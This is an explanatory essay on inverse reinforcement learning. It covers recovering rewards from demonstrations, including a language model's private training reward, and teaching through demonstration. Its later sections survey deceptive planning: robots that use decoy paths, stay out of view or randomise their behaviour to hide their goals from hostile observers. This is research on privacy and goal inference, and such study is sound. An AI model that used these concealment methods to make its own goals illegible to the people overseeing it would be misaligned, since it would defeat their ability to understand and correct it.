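Cao and colleagues prove that this works for any function *V*. Whatever values an observer assigns to the situations, exactly one reward produces both those values and the teacher's policy. With two places and two actions, the reward consists of four numbers. The policy supplies only two independent numbers, because the probabilities at each place add up to 1. It contains no information about the other two, *V*(office) and *V*(depot), so the observer can choose them freely. Raising both by the same amount just adds a constant to every reward, so only the difference between them matters.

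With γ = 0.9, setting *V* to 0 everywhere gives a reward equal to the logarithm of each probability, which favours going to the depot. Setting *V*(depot) to 10 and *V*(office) to 0 gives a reward that favours leaving the depot.

| Place | Action | Ends at | Depot-seeking reward | Depot-leaving reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Move | Depot | −0.22 | −9.22 |
| Office | Stay | Office | −1.61 | −1.61 |
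| Depot | Stay | Depot | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| Depot | Move | Office | −1.61 | 8.39 |

The depot-leaving reward gives the robot 8.39 for leaving the depot and −9.22 for going there, yet the robot still goes there 80% of the time. From the office, moving to the depot incurs the 9.22 penalty but leads to a place with a value of 10, or 9 after discounting. Moving is therefore worth −0.22 in total, compared with −1.61 for staying. At the depot, staying is worth 0.78 + 9 = 9.78, compared with 8.39 for moving. In both places, the better option is ahead by 1.39, so the robot chooses it 80% of the time.

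The difference between the two rewards is −9 for entering the depot, +1 for each step spent there, and +10 for leaving. For a teacher who discounts the next step by 10%, these amounts cancel out, so they don't influence the choice. This kind of adjustment is called potential shaping, and it leaves the best policy unchanged however large the adjustment is.

*V* = 0 is also the solution that a behavioural clone already contains. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that an engineer can take the logarithm of the cloned policy's probabilities and treat the result as a reward. This reward explains the behaviour perfectly but contains no information beyond the behaviour itself.

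### How a change of horizon exposes the goal

Now suppose the teacher cares only about the immediate reward (γ = 0). The deposit becomes a loss, because its return comes too late to count. The teacher still sends the robot to the depot 80% of the time under the depot-seeking reward, but only about 0.05% of the time under the depot-leaving reward. An observer who sees one demonstration with γ = 0 as well as the original can tell which reward is the real one.

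Less drastic changes also work, but they require more observations. Under the depot-leaving reward, the share of choices that lead to the depot falls to 60% at γ = 0.8 and to 7% at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.89 it is still 78%, and an observer would need more than 2,000 recorded choices for the difference from 80% to be twice the sampling error.

A job with a fixed end has a similar effect. If the robot shuts down after a set number of steps and nothing afterwards counts, a teacher with the depot-leaving reward behaves exactly like one with the depot-seeking reward on every step except the last, when the robot almost always ends up at the office. Cao and colleagues show that, under fairly mild conditions, watching jobs with a known end is enough to recover a fixed reward up to a constant. Two-step jobs would be enough for this robot, but the observer never sees the difference if the recording always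 stops one step early.

The environment can also change while the teacher's patience stays the same. Suppose a sticky door blocks half of the robot's moves, and the robot is rewarded for attempting a move whether or not it succeeds. With γ = 0.9, the depot-seeking teacher at the office still tries for the depot 80% of the time, but the depot-leaving teacher only 64%, because the robot may now have to wait several steps to get its deposit back.

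The general theorem covers two teachers with the same reward but different discount factors or different environments. If the two settings differ enough, the teachers' policies determine the reward up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. For the robot, any two different discount factors are enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also examines two teachers who share an environment and differ only in their discount factors. When the settings are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the inferred reward.

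### What an observer may already know

An observer who knows something about the goal from elsewhere may not need a second setting. Suppose they know that the teacher cares only about where the robot is, not about how it got there or what it does next. One value of *V* fits this description, with the depot 1.54 above the office. Each step that begins at the depot is then worth 1.54 more than one that begins at the office, whichever action follows. The observer can therefore identify the reward from a single setting, apart from the irrelevant constant.

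Or suppose the observer knows that standing still earns nothing in either place. Economists often make this kind of assumption, setting the payoff of doing nothing to zero. The formula then gives 13.86 for each trip to the depot and −13.86 for each trip back. This is very different from the previous answer, but each is correct if its assumption is. A teacher who relies on the mathematics to keep the goal hidden may therefore be wrong about what the observer knows. One remark about the cost of an idle robot may be enough to reveal the goal.

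### Perfect, noisy and irrational teachers

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what an observer still cannot know about the reward after watching different kinds of teacher for an unlimited time. They call a reward partially identifiable when the data narrow it down without determining it.

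Their results imply that a perfect teacher reveals less than one who makes mistakes. If the teacher always sends the robot to the depot, the observer learns that this is better, but it could be better by 0.001 or by 1,000. When the noisy teacher sends it there 80% of the time, the observer can infer that the advantage is 1.39, because a Boltzmann-rational teacher makes a mistake less often when it would lose more reward. The deposit remains unknown in both cases. If the reward can depend on where an action leads as well as on the action itself, the observer can recover only the average reward over the possible outcomes.

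A teacher can reveal more about the goal by answering questions than by demonstrating the task. Suppose the teacher repeatedly compares short pieces of behaviour, including single steps, and picks the better one with Boltzmann noise. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited answers of this kind determine the reward for everything that can happen in the environment, including the deposit. A teacher who has kept the goal out of the demonstrations could therefore still reveal it by rating the learner's attempts.

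All of these results assume that the observer knows how the teacher turns goals into actions. Citing a 2018 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, Skalse and colleagues describe inverse reinforcement learning as inverting a model of the expert's planning. If the teacher's rationality is unknown, the observer doesn't know which model to invert. The robot's 80% could equally come from a teacher who wants the robot at the depot and usually chooses well, one with exactly the opposite reward who usually chooses badly, or one who doesn't care and is following a habit. More data wouldn't distinguish them, because all three produce the same data.

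Even when a teacher chooses well, the observer has to know how reliably they do so. The formula above sets a consistency parameter to 1. For a less consistent teacher with a parameter of 0.5, the advantage of going to the depot has to be 2.77 instead of 1.39 to produce the same 80%.

Inferring a goal from behaviour requires an assumption about how closely the behaviour follows the goal. The need for this assumption does little to protect a secret, since a landlord watching a firm's loading bay will assume that the staff mostly do what serves the firm, and will usually be right. It is a bigger problem for accuracy, because people are rarely perfect or exactly Boltzmann-rational. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that under the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely, any policy that gives every action some probability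 can be explained by some reward, whether or not the teacher was following that reward. An observer can therefore get a precise but wrong answer, and nothing in the calculation will reveal the error.

### Does a more capable learner cost the teacher more privacy?

A learner that has seen only one setting is likely to fail in another. If the teacher has the depot-leaving reward and someone fits the sticky door, the clone will still try for the depot 80% of the time, while the teacher would now do so only 64% of the time. The teacher can fix this by demonstrating again with the sticky door in place, but an observer who sees both demonstrations can then calculate the size of the deposit. Varied demonstrations help the learner cope with new situations, but they also narrow down what the reward could be.

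The two effects don't always occur together. Starting the robot from more places in the same building, or letting it recover from more mistakes, makes a clone much more reliable. It also shows the observer more of the policy, including what the teacher does in places that earlier recordings missed. But once the observer knows the policy everywhere, further variety of this kind reveals nothing, and *V* remains undetermined. The serious loss of privacy comes from changing how the environment responds or how far ahead the teacher looks.

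In theory, demonstrations in two sufficiently different settings determine the whole reward up to a constant. Further settings reveal nothing more about it, though the learner may still benefit from them. A teacher who wants to keep the goal private should therefore think carefully before demonstrating in a second building, but has little reason to refuse a third if the first two were very different.

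Some results suggest that a learner can still make good use of a wrong reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that every reward that fits the teacher gives the same difference in value between any two policies, provided the environment and the discount factor stay the same. For the robot, always heading for the depot is worth 13.86 more than always staying at the office under the depot-seeking reward. The difference is the same under the depot-leaving reward, which penalises the first trip by 9.22. A learner could therefore compare policies that the teacher never demonstrated, and even find a better one than the teacher's, without knowing which reward is real.

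But that theorem covers transfer to new behaviour in a familiar environment, and it doesn't help when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the reward may depend on where an action leads, a learned reward can be almost completely unconstrained wherever the new environment differs from the old one. In the original building every move succeeded, so the recordings contain no information about what a failed move is worth. A learner could treat failure as harmless or as a disaster and still fit the data, so behind the sticky door it could end up never trying to move.

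So the trade-off holds for changes in the environment or the horizon, and is much weaker for variety within one setting. It also applies only to the reward as the model defines it. With two very different demonstrations, the landlord might calculate exactly how much each trip to the depot is worth to the firm. The result would still not include the lease negotiations, although the landlord could probably guess about them.

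### Rewards written as code

Working systems don't need to recover the exact reward to be useful, or to reveal what a task is for. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, use a language model to write the reward as a Python program that a person can read. It works in stages:

1. The language model studies recordings of an expert and writes a set of candidate programs. Each should give high scores to the expert's situations and low scores to those that an untrained agent reached.
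2. The system tests the candidates, shows the model the situations that a promising one scored badly, and asks for a corrected version. It keeps the best programs and repeats the process.
3. An agent trains on the best program. If necessary, the agent's own behaviour then becomes a new set of negative examples for the next round.

On 20 tasks in BabyAI, a simulated world of rooms, doors and coloured objects, eight expert recordings per task were enough for the programs to reach an accuracy of 1.0 on recordings held back for testing. This accuracy means that each program scored all the expert's situations above the negative ones, not that it matched the true reward. The researchers then trained agents on the programs and measured how often the agents succeeded. For comparison, they trained other agents on the true reward and with Ho and Ermon's adversarial imitation, which received 2,000 expert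 recordings per task.

| Task | True reward | GRACE's program | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Open the matching door | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Several tasks at once | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

The matching-door result shows the limits of that accuracy figure. A program can tell success from failure perfectly and still give poor guidance to an agent that is far from succeeding. When that happened, Sapora and colleagues asked the language model to reshape the reward so that it rose steadily along the expert's path. Much like adding a deposit, this changes the reward to help the learner and takes it further from whatever the expert had in mind.

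An observer who wants to know the purpose of a task may not mind if the code returns the wrong number, because code that checks whether the agent has reached a red ball still reveals the goal. The tests made the goal easier to discover in some respects. Because a BabyAI task ends when the agent succeeds, the researchers counted only the last situation in each expert recording as a positive example, which points to the goal. When one program had to cover many tasks, its input included a written statement of the goal.

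The team also tried the method on recordings of people using the Clock app on Android phones, an early step towards inferring a user's intent from screen recordings. With twelve demonstrations of setting a timer and eight of each of two stopwatch tasks, the method again reached an accuracy of 1.0. But the negative examples came from other apps, such as the calculator, so a program could have done well partly by recognising the Clock app.

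Simulated walking robots were harder for GRACE. On the humanoid, whose situation takes a long list of numbers to describe, agents trained on GRACE's rewards scored 5,809 with GPT-4o and 5,921 with Qwen3-Coder-30B. Agents trained on the true reward scored 6,455, and adversarial imitation with 200 recordings scored 6,521. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language models had trouble reasoning over so many numbers. Newer models may well do better.

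### Recovering a language model's training reward

Companies often train language models with a reward model, a separate network that scores responses according to human preferences. A company can keep the reward model private while letting the public use the language model. Each response is then a demonstration of a goal that nobody outside the company has seen.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested whether a model's outputs reveal the reward it was trained on. They trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. They then paired non-toxic responses from the trained models with toxic ones from the same models before this training, and fitted a reward that scored the non-toxic responses higher. On 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, the recovered rewards classified 84.15% correctly for the smaller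 model and 88.52% for the larger one.

The recovered rewards also worked as training targets. The smaller model originally had a 12.4% probability of producing toxic text on a standard set of prompts. Training on the true reward reduced this to 6.7%, and training on the recovered one to 6.2%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The larger model started at 23.7% and fell to 22.2% with the true reward and 22.3% with the recovered one. But Joselowitz and colleagues knew in advance that toxicity was the target and chose their examples to match. The experiment shows that an observer can reconstruct a goal they already suspect, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

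They also found the ambiguity that the theory predicts. Eight of the rewards they saved during fitting classified sentences about equally well, but some punished toxic sentences heavily while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. The classification results could not show which reward was closest to the original.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, worked with a larger model, Llama-2-7B, and five different reward models. Their method rests on a formula for what this kind of training does. If the training maximises a reward *R* while limiting how far the model drifts from its original version, then for a prompt *x* and a response *y*,

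$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{original}}(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

where β is the strength of the limit. This resembles the formula for the robot with γ set to 0. The method treats a whole response as a single action with nothing after it, so there is no future value to hide behind. The unknown *c*(*x*) is the same for every response to a given prompt and can't change which response scores higher. A language model trained this way is therefore more exposed than the robot's teacher, whose unknown *V* could reverse the immediate reward for going to the depot.

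To avoid calculating these probabilities, Beigi and colleagues gave a new network one response from the trained model and four from the original, and taught it to pick out the trained model's response. The score it learned to assign is the recovered reward. Its rankings correlated with those of the true reward models at 0.81 to 0.89, and it agreed with them on 84% to 88% of choices between two responses. The correlation rose from 0.79 to 0.89 as the number of pairs grew from 5,000 to 50,000.

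The researchers then trained fresh copies of the original model on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 preferred the copies' responses to those of the models trained on the true rewards 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no detectable difference. Fine-tuning the original model directly on the trained model's responses won only 38.5% of comparisons. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a copy to favour the trained model's responses over the original's without first learning a separate reward, won 49.6%, compared with 48.1% for the recovered reward. An outsider who only wants to reproduce the behaviour therefore doesn't need to infer the goal first.

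The method needs responses from both versions of the model, so it is harder for outsiders to use when a company never releases the original. Beigi and colleagues also broke the recovered reward into components that people could interpret. In a model that had learned to pad its answers, they found 22 components linked to the problem, including ones for repetition and needless caveats. To find them, they needed a small set of responses, typically 100 to 500, already known to show the fault, so the method is less useful to an observer who doesn't know what to look for.

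## Demonstrations designed to make the goal clear

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the teacher is just doing the task. But a teacher who knows someone is watching can act differently to control part of what the demonstration reveals. For example, a cook who has handled raw chicken will wash their hands before touching anything else. If a beginner is watching, the cook may wash them slowly and in full view, so that the beginner realises raw meat mustn't touch other food. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to distinguish showing a task from merely doing it.

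### Choosing actions for their effect on beliefs

Their model builds showing out of doing in three steps:

1. Someone who is doing the task is Boltzmann-rational, which gives each path *j* a probability *P*<sub>do</sub>(*j*|*R*) under each possible reward function *R*.
2. An observer who sees the path uses these probabilities to update their belief in each reward function, *P*<sub>obs</sub>(*R*|*j*).
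3. Someone who is showing the task anticipates this inference and favours paths that would lead the observer to the right reward:

$$P_{\text{show}}(j\mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{obs}}(R\mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'} P_{\text{obs}}(R\mid j')^{\alpha}}$$

The number α sets how selective the teacher is. At α = 0 the teacher picks paths at random, and at very high values the teacher always picks the most convincing one. The reward the teacher earns along the way affects the choice only through what the observer expects.

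*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) has a small example that can be put into this formula. A robot knows that it may use the pavement and thinks there is a 50% chance that it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, both routes are equally good, so a person who is just walking takes each of them half the time. If grass is forbidden, they always take the pavement. Seeing the person cross the grass therefore makes an observer certain that it is allowed, while seeing them take the pavement lowers the observer's belief that it is allowed from one half to one third. Because crossing the grass is much more informative and no worse as a route, a teacher who wants to show that grass is allowed will cross it 75% of the time at α = 1 and 90% of the time at α = 2.

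### Two experiments with people

Ho and colleagues tested whether people behave this way. In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goal squares. People in the "do" group earned a bonus for reaching the correct square. People in the "show" group earned a bonus that depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. The partner had not been told where the reward was. One goal could be reached by going up and then right, or right and then up, but going right first looked like heading for a different goal.

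Each of the two goals where the route mattered had three trials. The show group took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 of the three, and the do group on 1.05. The partner would have learned the location anyway when the player arrived, so people were signalling even when they hardly needed to. The show group also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

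The lesson in the second experiment was more complicated because orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty, which gave eight possible reward functions. All 58 participants knew which colours were safe and earned points for their own moves. The show group also knew that another person would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as well as their own.

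| Behaviour | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after reaching the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Average number of returns to a square already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

People in the show group wandered across several safe colours and went back and forth between them. This didn't reduce their scores, because extra steps on safe tiles had no penalty. Ho and colleagues then gave both groups' paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that the teacher is only doing the task. It recovered the rewards more accurately from the show group's paths, so an observer can learn more from a demonstration designed to teach, even without knowing that it was.

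### Legible and predictable motion

Robots can also move in ways that help people nearby see what they are about to do. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished two qualities of motion that can conflict. Motion is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently, and predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect.

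Suppose two cups stand 20 cm apart, a metre from a robot, and the robot reaches for the one on the right. A straight reach is predictable, but for much of the way it looks almost the same as a reach for the other cup. If the hand first swings out to the right, an observer can tell sooner which cup it is going for.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, calculate how much sooner. Let *C*<sub>G</sub>(*x*) be the lowest cost of getting from point *x* to goal *G*. After the hand has moved from its start *S* to a point *Q*, the observer's belief is

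$$P(G\mid S\to Q) \propto P(G)\,\exp\bigl(C_G(S) - C_G(Q)\bigr)$$

The observer's estimate depends on how much closer the hand has come to each goal. Suppose the cost is distance in units of 10 cm, and the observer starts with no preference between the cups. When the hand is halfway along the straight path, the observer gives the right-hand cup a probability of 55%. If the hand is equally far forward but has swung 30 cm to the right, the probability is 73%. Going through that point makes the whole path about 12% longer.

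A path's legibility score is the average probability of the true goal over the whole motion, with early moments weighted more heavily. Dragan and Srinivasa's planner starts with the predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise this score. These adjustments produce exaggerated movements like the swing to the right, although nobody programmed the planner to exaggerate.

Researchers showed 432 people videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a person, each reaching for a target with either a legible motion, meant to make the target clear, or a predictable one, meant to match what viewers expect. Some viewers stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the target, and scored more for a correct answer if they gave it early. Scores averaged 6.75 for legible motions and 5.73 for predictable ones, a statistically significant but small difference; random guessing would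 have scored 2.5. Other viewers rated how well each motion matched their expectations. They rated the predictable motion, a straight reach, higher for the dot and the person, but not for HERB. Some thought, for instance, that the robot's hand would knock over the other object or that its arm couldn't reach straight ahead. A teacher who wants to be clear therefore has to know what the observer considers normal.

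Too much exaggeration can make the goal less clear. In a follow-up study, 90 people saw only the first half of a motion. They were more confident about the target when the exaggeration was moderate than when it was absent or extreme. Extreme exaggeration also made them more inclined to think that the robot wasn't heading for either object. The formula assumes that the robot is pursuing one of the listed goals, but people stop assuming this when its behaviour becomes too strange.

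### Why an efficient demonstration can be a poor lesson

Someone who makes coffee efficiently won't show a watching robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot has been on the heat too long. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to explain why a teacher might accept a less efficient demonstration. It describes teaching as a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot aims to serve the human's goal, so it doesn't start wanting coffee for itself. A less efficient demonstration can be worthwhile because the human also benefits from what the robot does later.

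In the paper's main example, each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. The robot expects the human to make whatever has the most immediate value. If it sees the human make two staples, it learns only that θ is below 0.5. The average of the remaining values is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples.

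| Human makes | Human's items are worth | Robot makes | Robot's items are worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot's work. Making one of each always leads to a total of 51, whereas making two staples leads to 92 × (1 − θ). The human should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A human who ignored the robot would have a reason to make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. Making one of each also reveals more about θ. An observer who knows the human's strategy and sees one of each can place θ within a range of about 0.11, while two staples from a human who ignored the robot leave a range of 0.5.

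Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulated experiment in which a teacher steered a robot around a grid for half of the available time. The robot then started from a random place and acted alone. The reward was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, and the researchers tried 500 random sets of weights. One simulated teacher simply maximised reward during the demonstration. The other chose the path τ with the highest value of

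$$\phi(\tau)\cdot\theta \;-\; \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2$$

Here θ is the list of true weights and φ(τ) is the path's feature totals, so the first term is the reward earned along the path. φ<sub>θ</sub> contains the totals the robot would expect on average from someone with those weights. The second term penalises paths that differ from this expectation, and η sets the size of the penalty. In the paper's illustrated example, the efficient teacher went to the best spot and stayed there, while the instructive teacher visited both areas of high reward.

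The main measure was regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its inferred weights instead of the true ones. Two other measures compared the inferred reward with the true one, both directly and through the behaviour each would produce. The instructive teacher did better on all three. Its lessons worked best when the robot expected a competent but imperfect teacher, rather than a perfect one whose behaviour would fit many different rewards.

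### Fitting the demonstration to the observer

A teacher can also choose a demonstration to suit what the observer already believes. *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024) uses a delivery robot that avoids mud if the detour is short enough. Seeing the robot take a detour is informative to someone who expected it to drive straight through, but not to someone who already knew how far it would detour to avoid mud. When Lee chose demonstrations that differed from what people were likely to expect, people became better at predicting the robot's behaviour on difficult tests, although learning could take more mental effort.

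The same approach lets a teacher show less. *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study in which children showed other children how a toy worked, and left out some of its functions if they had seen the other child play with a similar toy. The paper's simulated teachers work in a similar way. The teacher watches the learner do a simple task, infers the learner's goal and how far it can see, and then picks the demonstration that maximizes the learner's expected reward minus a penalty for teaching. In the simulations this penalty depends on the demonstration's length, but a teacher with a private goal could add a penalty for disclosing it.

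The end of a demonstration often reveals the most about its goal. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) found that the most informative actions to communicate were those that directly achieved the goal, usually the last ones in the plan. The next most informative were those that best distinguished between the remaining explanations. Cutting off the end of a recording would therefore hide much about the goal, but it would also keep the learner from seeing how to finish the job.

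### When the learner expects a lesson and doesn't get one

A learner that knows it is watching a lesson can also draw conclusions from what the teacher leaves out. In the grass example, a very selective teacher would always cross the grass if it were allowed, so a learner that expects such a teacher and sees someone take the pavement concludes that grass is forbidden. But someone who was just walking would take the pavement half the time even if grass were allowed, so the learner may be certain of something false. The opposite mistake is less serious, because the learner's belief moves in the right direction but not far enough. If the person was giving a lesson and the learner didn't realise it, then after seeing them take the pavement, the learner still thinks there is a one-third chance that grass is allowed, when it should have ruled this out.

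Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in every task where the human and the robot share the same payoff. They call a person who is simply doing the task literal and one who is teaching pedagogic, and they use the same words for robots that expect each kind of person. If *U*(human, robot) is the payoff, then

$$U(\text{ped}, \text{ped}) \ge U(\text{ped}, \text{lit}) \ge U(\text{lit}, \text{lit}) \ge U(\text{lit}, \text{ped})$$

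The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic human. The second holds because pedagogic humans adapt their behaviour to the literal robot, and the model assumes that this never worsens the result. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal human. The worst combination is therefore a literal human with a pedagogic robot, which wrongly assumes that the human is teaching.

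Milli and Dragan reanalysed the data from the coloured-tile experiment. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worst with people who were only doing the task. More surprisingly, it did no better than the literal robot even with people who were trying to teach. Its accuracy with them was slightly lower, but not significantly. One reason is that the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the people who had been asked to teach, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of those who were only doing the task. In a simulation with the same 70% share of pedagogic teachers, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, so people must also depart from the model in other ways. Giving the robot a more accurate model of the teachers didn't help.

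A teacher who wants to reveal little should therefore do the task normally and make sure that the learner doesn't mistake it for a lesson. If the office robot's teacher never enters the yard because there is no reason to go there, a learner expecting a lesson may decide that the yard is dangerous. This mistake keeps the teacher's real goal hidden but makes the learner do the job worse. A firm is also likely to reveal less by recording staff at their usual work than by asking them to "show the robot what to do", since Ho and colleagues' participants gave extra signals when asked to show.

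This advice applies only to learners that infer goals, because a behavioural clone copies actions without inferring what they were meant to convey. Milli and Dragan's proof also doesn't cover a teacher who hides the goal, since such a teacher does worse when the learner infers it correctly and so doesn't share the learner's payoff.

### Clear to one observer and unclear to another

Sometimes a teacher wants to reveal the goal to some observers and hide it from others. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) plan paths for a robot with several observers, each of whom sees only part of the area. Each observer has a weight between −1 and 1, which is positive for friendly observers, whom the robot should inform, and negative for hostile ones, whom it should not. The planner looks for a path that is legible to the friendly observers and illegible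 to the hostile ones, counting only what each can see. To hide its goal from a hostile observer, the robot can head for a decoy goal while in view or stay out of view.

The simulations used Dragan and Srinivasa's formula to model the observers' beliefs. A higher score means a clearer goal, and the straight path is included for comparison.

| What the observers see | Path | Friendly observer | Hostile observer |
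|---|---|---|---|
| Partly different areas | Straight | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| | Decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| | Avoidance | 0.540 | 0 |
| Friendly observer's area lies inside the hostile one's | Straight | 0.431 | 0.442 |
| | Decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 |
| Hostile observer's area lies inside the friendly one's | Straight | 0.442 | 0.431 |
| | Decoy | 0.369 | 0.368 |

The robot could inform one observer without informing the other when they saw partly different areas, but both scores fell together when one area lay entirely inside the other. The observers start with the same beliefs and reason in the same way, so they reach the same conclusion from the same path.

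The firm could use the first arrangement against its landlord by demonstrating the job indoors, where only the robot sees it. This would help much less if the firm wanted its own auditor to learn the goal but not the contractor's robot, because the robot has to see the whole demonstration to copy it. The auditor would need to know something beforehand that the robot doesn't, such as which goals are possible.

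The planner also needs to know where each observer is looking and whose side they are on, and it assumes that neither changes. Yammanuru and colleagues point out that an observer who sees the same deception repeatedly may learn to recognise it. This is a particular problem for a robot that makes the same trip every day.

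## Hiding the goal while still acting well

A robot can't stay out of view of a learner that needs to see the whole demonstration. To keep its goal private, it has to complete the task while giving a false impression of the goal, or no clear one. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) calls this deceptive reinforcement learning and describes it as the dual of inverse reinforcement learning, because the agent's behaviour resists or misleads attempts to infer its goal. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) separates three aims: making the observer believe any wrong goal, making them believe a particular wrong goal, and leaving them undecided between two goals.

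Suppose the robot ends each run at one of three places, and a run is worth 1 to the firm if it ends at the office, 2 at the yard and 3 at the depot. These values come from an example in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024). A robot that always goes to the depot earns 3 but shows everyone that the depot is best, while one that chooses at random reveals nothing but earns only 2 on average. A useful method of concealment has to earn more than 2 on average without revealing how the three places rank.

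### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about the data behind it. In this case the data are the reward function and the result is the policy that comes out of training. Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021), in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, call two reward functions adjacent if the distance between them (the square root of the summed squared differences) is at most 1. A randomised training procedure *M* is differentially private if, for all adjacent rewards *R* and *R*′ and every set *S* of possible outputs,

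$$P\bigl(M(R)\in S\bigr) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P\bigl(M(R')\in S\bigr) + \delta$$

The number ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a small allowance for rare failures. A smaller budget requires more noise. Leaving δ aside, a budget of 0.1 means that no policy is more than 1.105 times as probable under one reward as under an adjacent one. An observer who starts out 50% sure which of the two rewards is real can end up at most 52.5% sure. With a budget of 10, the ratio can reach 22,000, which gives hardly any protection.

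The guarantee's weakness is that it applies directly only to adjacent rewards. The rewards (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 3.9) are adjacent, so the guarantee covers the exact value of the depot. The reverse order, (3, 2, 1), is 2.83 away, which takes three steps between adjacent rewards, so the ratio can be as high as *e*<sup>3ε</sup>. If the firm writes the same values as 100, 200 and 300, reversing the order takes 283 steps, and even a budget of 0.1 then gives almost no guarantee of hiding which place the firm prefers. Chirra and colleagues similarly object that two rewards can be close together and still share properties that a teacher would want to hide, such as which policies they rank highest.

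Prakash and colleagues tested how much protection the noise gives in practice. They built 24 versions of FrozenLake, a grid world in which an agent must cross slippery ice to a goal without falling into holes. They trained agents with eight private methods, which added noise either to the agent's value estimates or to the training of its neural network. They ran each method at nine privacy budgets, from 0.1 to infinity (no noise), and repeated every experiment ten times. To simulate an attack, they applied Ng and Russell's linear programming method to each finished policy and measured how far the reconstructed reward was from the real one.

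On all four distance measures, the attacker's error was about the same whatever the privacy budget, and agents trained with heavy noise revealed as much about their goals as agents trained with none. In one small grid, the attacker could identify a bar of obstacles along the right-hand side from a supposedly private policy. Seven of the eight methods earned similar returns, but the eighth, which added noise to the whole value function, did much worse.

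This result is a little hard to interpret because the attack was the simplest available and made sizeable errors even without noise, so noise may have had little room to make it worse. But it does show that a teacher can't tell the level of protection from the budget. Prakash and colleagues expect the gap to matter more as inverse reinforcement learning improves.

### Randomising as much as the job allows

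In 2006 Praveen Paruchuri and others proposed a more direct approach. The user sets a minimum acceptable return, and the agent then behaves as randomly as it can without falling below it:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathcal{H}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\ \ge\ E_{\min}$$

Here 𝓗 is the policy's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its actions are. Unlike a privacy budget, *E*<sub>min</sub> shows the user exactly how much performance they are giving up.

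Chirra and colleagues prove that the method reveals a lot about the goal. The most random policy with a given return is the policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent whose reward is λ*r*, the true reward multiplied by a positive number λ. Lowering the minimum return lowers λ, but λ stays positive until the agent acts completely at random. An observer who knows the full policy can therefore use maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes this kind of agent, to recover a reward that ranks all possible policies correctly. The observer can't recover the reward's scale or anything like the deposit that cancelled out of the robot's choices earlier, but neither affects the ranking.

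The three places show how this happens.

| Minimum average return | Office | Yard | Depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 11.6% | 26.8% | 61.6% |
| 2.1 | 28.5% | 33.1% | 38.5% |
| 2.0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

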